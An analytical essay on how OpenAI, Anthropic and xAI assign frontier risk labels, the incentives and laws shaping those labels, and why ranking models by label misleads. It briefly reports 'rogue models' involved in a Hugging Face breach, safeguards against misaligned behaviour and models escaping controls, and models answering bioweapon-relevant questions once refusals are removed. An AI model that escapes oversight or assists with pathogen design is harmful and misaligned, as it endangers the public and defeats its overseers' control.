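Developers' choices so far count somewhat against publicity as the main reason for high labels. If it were the main reason, developers with weaker models would have the most to gain, because they could declare a frightening level to look advanced. Yet none of the labelled models in the table was far behind the best of its time, and xAI declared no level for Grok 4, even though it described the model's biology abilities as expert-level. There are few cases, though, and a weak developer might fear that testers would expose it.

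Outsiders can check whether the reasons companies publish for their decisions are consistent with the test results and with one another, but they cannot determine the executives' motives. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a label that it withheld from the similar o3, so outsiders can say that capability does not explain the difference.

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. These records would still be imperfect evidence of motive, because people don't always write down embarrassing reasons.

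### The charge that a label was too low

After the Hugging Face breach, critics accused OpenAI of the opposite fault. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), they said the two models involved seemed to have reached Critical. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. A Critical designation would have required OpenAI to halt development.

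Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased model was Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition. But he thought this could be disputed, because the definition requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear how severe the flaws in this case were.

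OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it was conducting a review. It may have wanted to avoid the cost of a halt, or it may not have finished the review.

Thirteen days after the article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI stated that Astra had played no part in the breach, so the announcement did not answer the critics. It does show that OpenAI was willing to declare a burdensome risk level. But the breach had already forced the company to strengthen its security, so declaring that level was probably less of a burden in August than it would have been in June.

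OpenAI was also applying rules it had meant to replace. In April 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

Before OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, it must rigorously confirm that the rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI published the framework, critics objected to its statement that "we may adjust our requirements" in such a case. That statement omits these important conditions.

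Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a comparable model at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3 if it judged that this would add little risk. A rival with the same clause could not use it to go even lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. The clause should therefore keep the two from repeatedly lowering their protection in response to each other. It is a much weaker limit when the rival has no safeguards at all, because OpenAI would only have to stay above 0.

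Anthropic's clause in the 2025 policy was looser. It also covered a rival that was on track to pass a threshold soon. Anthropic did not promise to remain more protective than that rival, but it did promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Both clauses change the safeguards but not the label. Pressure from competitors should therefore lead to a High model with weaker safeguards rather than an unlabelled one. But OpenAI has to announce any use of its clause, while a decision that a model is just below High attracts much less attention. A company that wanted to weaken its safeguards quietly would therefore find it easier to leave off the label. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has done this, and neither company cited a competitor's conduct as its reason for any decision in the table.

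In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' protections, and to delaying its own models until it does, if all competitors with models capable of automating AI research can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

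Anthropic can still defend going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, but its approval rules make this argument harder to use casually. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, have to approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to approve it.

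### Does the law make a label costlier?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Penalties could run into millions of dollars. In Nolan's account, the law does not punish a company for declaring a high risk level. The level matters because it triggers promises in the company's framework, which the company can then break.

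Within weeks, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. The company said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

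The framework's wording supports the Midas Project. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for any company-wide or other large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, with no mention of autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk.

OpenAI's reading partly fits the requirement's purpose, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as an argument it can make in a safeguards report. This suggests that it should have made the argument in such a report instead of acting as if the requirement did not apply. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm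 or deny an investigation.

OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High, so it might have been able to rate the model just below that level and avoid this complaint. To that extent, the law makes a precautionary label riskier than no label. It may also discourage companies from attaching demanding promises to a risk level.

The risk of leaving a label off depends on the framework. Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic would have broken its own policy if it had kept a model at ASL-2 without showing that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI relies on holistic judgement, so a regulator would find it much harder to prove that a missing label broke a promise. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not guarantee any practices to reduce risk. If they are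 right, requiring OpenAI to follow it adds little.

Companies can also change their frameworks. Johnston described SB 53 as a low bar because companies can choose and revise their own plans, as long as they neither violate them nor lie about them. Anthropic removed its default for inconclusive evidence in February 2026, the month after the law took effect. The company gave other reasons for the wider rewrite, and the timing is very weak evidence of a legal motive.

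OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to its legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A company may therefore breach its better-known policy without breaching the document that matters legally, although a misleading public statement could still cause trouble.

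The legal documents and the labels also cover different dangers. SB 53 covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, a threshold far below OpenAI's for severe harm. A model below High could still pose a risk that the law covers. OpenAI's new document also includes harmful manipulation, whereas the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

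Nolan reports that the European Union has required frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing and implementing a safety framework. As in California, declaring a level could therefore expose a company to legal risk through the promises attached to that level, but the risk depends on what the company wrote in the framework it gives to regulators.

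## How rankings built from labels go wrong

Caution, incentives and policy wording all affect which label a company gives a model, so sorting models by label does not sort them by how dangerous they are. The biology labels of August 2025 are a good test case, because seven prominent models came out within four months and SecureBio had tested three of them on the same questions.

### Ranking seven models by label

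A reader could rank the seven models by treating OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3 as equal, since both call for stronger safeguards against helping novices, and putting any model without a label last. This produces three groups. The table compares each model's place in this ranking with its average score on four SecureBio tests, which cover text-only virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and world-class biology. The averages are calculated from the release-version scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.

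| Model | Label in August 2025 | Place by label | Average score | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | High | Joint 1st | | |
| GPT-5 | High | Joint 1st | 48.8% | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Joint 1st | | |
| o3 | Below High | Joint 4th | 49.1% | 1st |
| gpt-oss-120b | Below High | Joint 4th | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | Joint 4th | | |
| Grok 4 | None | 7th | 46.6% | 3rd |

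GPT-5's label puts it a whole group above o3, but its score is 0.3 points lower. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so it is fair to treat the two as level. With refusals removed, GPT-5 moves ahead, averaging 44.6% to o3's 43.7%.

Grok 4 comes last by label because xAI doesn't use capability levels, and last by score because it did badly on the world-class biology test. Without that test, o3 averages 50.8%, Grok 4 49.6% and GPT-5 49.2%, so Grok 4 scores about the same as a model two groups above it. On molecular biology alone, Grok 4 comes first.

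Seven models make 21 pairs, and the labels rank one model above the other in 15 of them. Only three of these 15 can be checked with the common scores. On average, the scores follow the expected order for both pairs that include Grok 4, but not for GPT-5 and o3.

### Why the blanks should stay blank

Not all the scores that companies published can be used to fill the gaps. SecureBio ran all four tests on a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous, and Wallace and colleagues report that this version was similar to o3 on average. Its scores should not be ranked alongside those of release versions, but they do suggest that gpt-oss was closer to GPT-5 than the labels imply.

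SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent by hand on only small selections of questions, many of which it had chosen because o3 usually failed them. A score on such a selection is weak evidence of how the model would do on the whole test.

Anthropic ran SecureBio's virology test on its own models, giving each model ten worked examples first. In Anthropic's chart, Opus 4 scores slightly above the older Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scores below it. These scores are useful for comparing Claude models with one another, but a different set-up could change them by more than the gaps between companies' scores.

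xAI measured 71% on the text-only virology questions for the consumer version of Grok 4, while SecureBio measured 45.8%. A ranking based on each company's own figures would probably put Grok 4 far ahead of all the other models.

Even when companies use the same test, they may report it differently. Reed and colleagues found that the reports for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version of the virology test with slightly different questions. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a baseline but no confidence intervals.

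### Counting suspicions as findings

All three models in the top group have precautionary labels, so the top of the ranking is a list of suspicions.

Suppose companies put a risk label on ten models, each with a 30% chance of having the dangerous ability. On average, three of them have it, so a reader who counts all ten as dangerous is wrong about the other seven, even though every company may have had good reason to be cautious.

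The same reader will probably worry too little about the unlabelled models. If ten such models each have a 10% chance of having the ability, on average one of them has it. OpenAI thought in April that o3 was close to the threshold, but a reader who sees only "below High" wouldn't know that.

### Reading a missing label as a low one

Grok 4 ranks last only because of the rule that a model with no label goes last. Without that rule it can't be ranked, because a model with no label could belong anywhere from first to seventh.

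Fortune avoided this mistake in July by treating xAI's missing safety tests as missing information, which is all they were.

A company can also call a risk low without testing for it. xAI did not evaluate Grok 4's radiological or nuclear abilities. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials closely, so it did not expect AI models to help much. The argument is plausible, but a reader who saw only the word "low" might think xAI had measured those abilities.

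### How a cut-off exaggerates a small gap

Suppose a company labels every model that scores at least 50 on some test. Model A's true ability is 49, model B's is 51 and model C's is 80. If the scores are accurate, only B and C get the label. A ranking based on the label then places B above A, although they differ by only two points, and ties B with C, although they differ by 29.

Scores also vary from run to run. In SecureBio's repeated runs, the standard deviation is typically about two points. If that holds here, a single run of each model gives B the label and A no label only about 48% of the time. About 43% of the time, both models or neither get the label. About 10% of the time, A gets the label and B does not, so ranking the models by label puts them in the wrong order.

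OpenAI's test on correcting laboratory protocols came close to this situation. In April, OpenAI reported that o3, with browsing on and refusals removed, was the only one of its models to score above the median expert's 42%. o3 scored 43% on the 108-question test, a lead of about one question. OpenAI later removed more cases in which the model might have looked up the answer, and o3's score fell below the median expert's.

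ChatGPT Agent was also below the median expert in July, when OpenAI gave it the High label. The model without the label had been above the median expert when OpenAI made its decision on it. OpenAI used several tests and its own judgement, so neither decision depended on that one comparison. But a reader who assumed that the High label went to models that beat the median expert would have been wrong about both.

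### Mixing thresholds and dates

The table ranks High and ASL-3 as equal, but OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with those of 2023. Suppose a novice would have a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4% with those of 2023 and 8% with a new model. The model makes success four times as likely by OpenAI's comparison and twice as likely by Anthropic's. If both companies set their threshold at three times, the model would reach High but not ASL-3, even though the companies agreed about what it can do.

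Comparing labels that one company assigned at different times causes a similar problem. OpenAI designated o3 in April, before it had treated any model as High in biology, and labeled GPT-5 in August. Putting both in one table assumes that OpenAI would have made the same decision about o3 in August, which is doubtful because the two models had such similar scores.

The model behind a name can change too. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that its comparison figures for live models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch, so the April label and an August score may belong to slightly different models. This probably matters little for o3 but could matter more for a product that a company updates often.

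### Confusing capability with remaining risk

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach "a high level of risk" under its framework. But the framework defines High by what a model can do. The article also describes new precautions against misuse, which could reduce the risk without changing a model's level.

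The reporter's wording is understandable, because OpenAI was using the same language. OpenAI called the level "our high risk threshold" in its April system card for o3, and Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also write that the framework defines "High risk".

GPT-5 is an example of how much a model's capability and risk can differ. With refusals removed, it scored 0.825 on SecureBio's long virology design task, but the release version refused every prompt in that task and in all the other multi-step tasks. The High label concerns the model's capability without refusals, which an ordinary user would not have encountered. An attacker might get past the refusals, so the release version's risk lies somewhere between what these two results suggest, but it can't be determined from the label or the score.

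A model can refuse a request and still help the user. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on designing DNA that would evade suppliers' screening. The model partly or completely refused 23% of the time, but it typically still submitted a partially correct answer.

Safeguards can also distort rankings by score. In the same tests, a model that SecureBio calls Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score below 10% and rank near the bottom. SecureBio instead scored only the questions the model answered, and on those it did better than the early GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% overall. SecureBio marked the result with a warning, which is sensible because the few questions a model agrees to answer may be easier or harder than the rest.

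xAI's "low" risk rating for Grok 4 does not belong in a column next to OpenAI's "High" either, because it already takes into account xAI's safeguards and the existing international controls on weapons.

### How the ranking punishes careful developers

Suppose three companies have identical models that lack the dangerous ability. Each test still has a 10% chance of giving a worrying result, and a company declares the higher level after any worrying result. A company that runs two tests has a 19% chance of declaring the higher level, one that runs ten has a 65% chance, and one that runs none has no chance.

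When models are ranked by label, the company that tested its model more will probably appear to have the more dangerous one. The effect would be smaller in practice, because tests overlap and companies weigh the results together. More testing is still worthwhile because it also finds more of the models that really are dangerous. The mistake is to read a label without considering how much testing went into it.

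Admitting uncertainty also moves a model up the ranking. If two companies have the same doubts about whether their models have a dangerous ability, the one that publishes its doubts and applies the label goes to the top of the list, and the one that publishes nothing goes to the bottom. Grok 4 had no published safety tests for its first six weeks and would have ranked last throughout that time. It would still have ranked last after xAI described its biology abilities as expert-level, because the ranking counts only assigned risk levels and xAI's warning didn't include one.

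Anthropic's planning trial is an example of evidence that could count against the company that gathered it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed one human uplift trial from Anthropic and none from the other six. The trial's result for Opus 4 was part of the reason Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Without the trial, the case for the label would have been weaker, even though the model would have been just as capable.

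The Institute avoided the mistake at this step. It recorded who had reported a trial and how the trial worked, and did not treat the others' lack of trials as evidence that their models were safer. In their review of eight developers, Ho and Berg also avoided it by comparing the tests instead of the labels.

Before the trial, Anthropic had planned to use ASL-3 for its next top model, so the trial may not have changed the label. But a company that cared about its place in such a ranking would have a reason to run fewer trials.

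### What labels are good for

A label is quite a good guide to what a company has promised to do. A customer who sees ASL-3 can predict that Anthropic's filters will block some legitimate biology questions, and a watchdog can check whether the promised protections are in place. Whether the model has crossed the threshold does not matter much for these purposes.

Labels can also match differences in ability when the company, the threshold and the standard of evidence stay the same. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under one version of its policy and released them on the same day. Opus 4 received the higher level and did better on most of the biology tests.

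The same guess fails for GPT-5 and o3, although they also come from one company with one written threshold. OpenAI labelled GPT-5 to prepare for later models, but it had not applied that reasoning to o3. So a fixed threshold is not enough to make labels comparable if the company changes how much evidence it requires or what else it considers.

A better defence of labels is that they could in principle summarise unpublished test results, which would make them more informative than the public scores. This defence seems weak for the models in the table, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI had seen their private results and both still said that their evidence for the higher labels was inconclusive.

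Comparisons of models' abilities should start with common tests. SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies, all tested in identical configurations, and combines the results into a single index of biology capability. It reports safeguard effectiveness separately, which avoids confusing what a model can do with what it will do.

Common tests also have limits. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer usefully distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter more for real-world risk. An overall score can hide such gains. For example, two models might both answer all 80 easy questions correctly on a 100-question test. If one also answers 5 of the 20 hard questions correctly and the other answers 15, they score 85% and 95%,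 even though the second model solves three times as many hard questions.

### How to report a label

An accurate report gives the company, the date, the danger, and whether the company found the ability, could not rule it out, or had another reason for its decision. This usually takes a sentence or two.

| Shorthand | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is high-risk | In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. |
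| Opus 4 reached ASL-3 | In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. |
| o3 is low-risk | In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 was close to its High threshold in biology but still below it. |
| Grok 4 has no risk level | xAI does not assign capability levels. In August 2025, it called Grok 4's biology abilities expert-level and rated the remaining risk as low with its safeguards in place. |

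Even a short headline can describe what the company did. "OpenAI applies bioweapon safeguards to GPT-5" is accurate and only one word longer than "GPT-5 poses high bioweapon risk".
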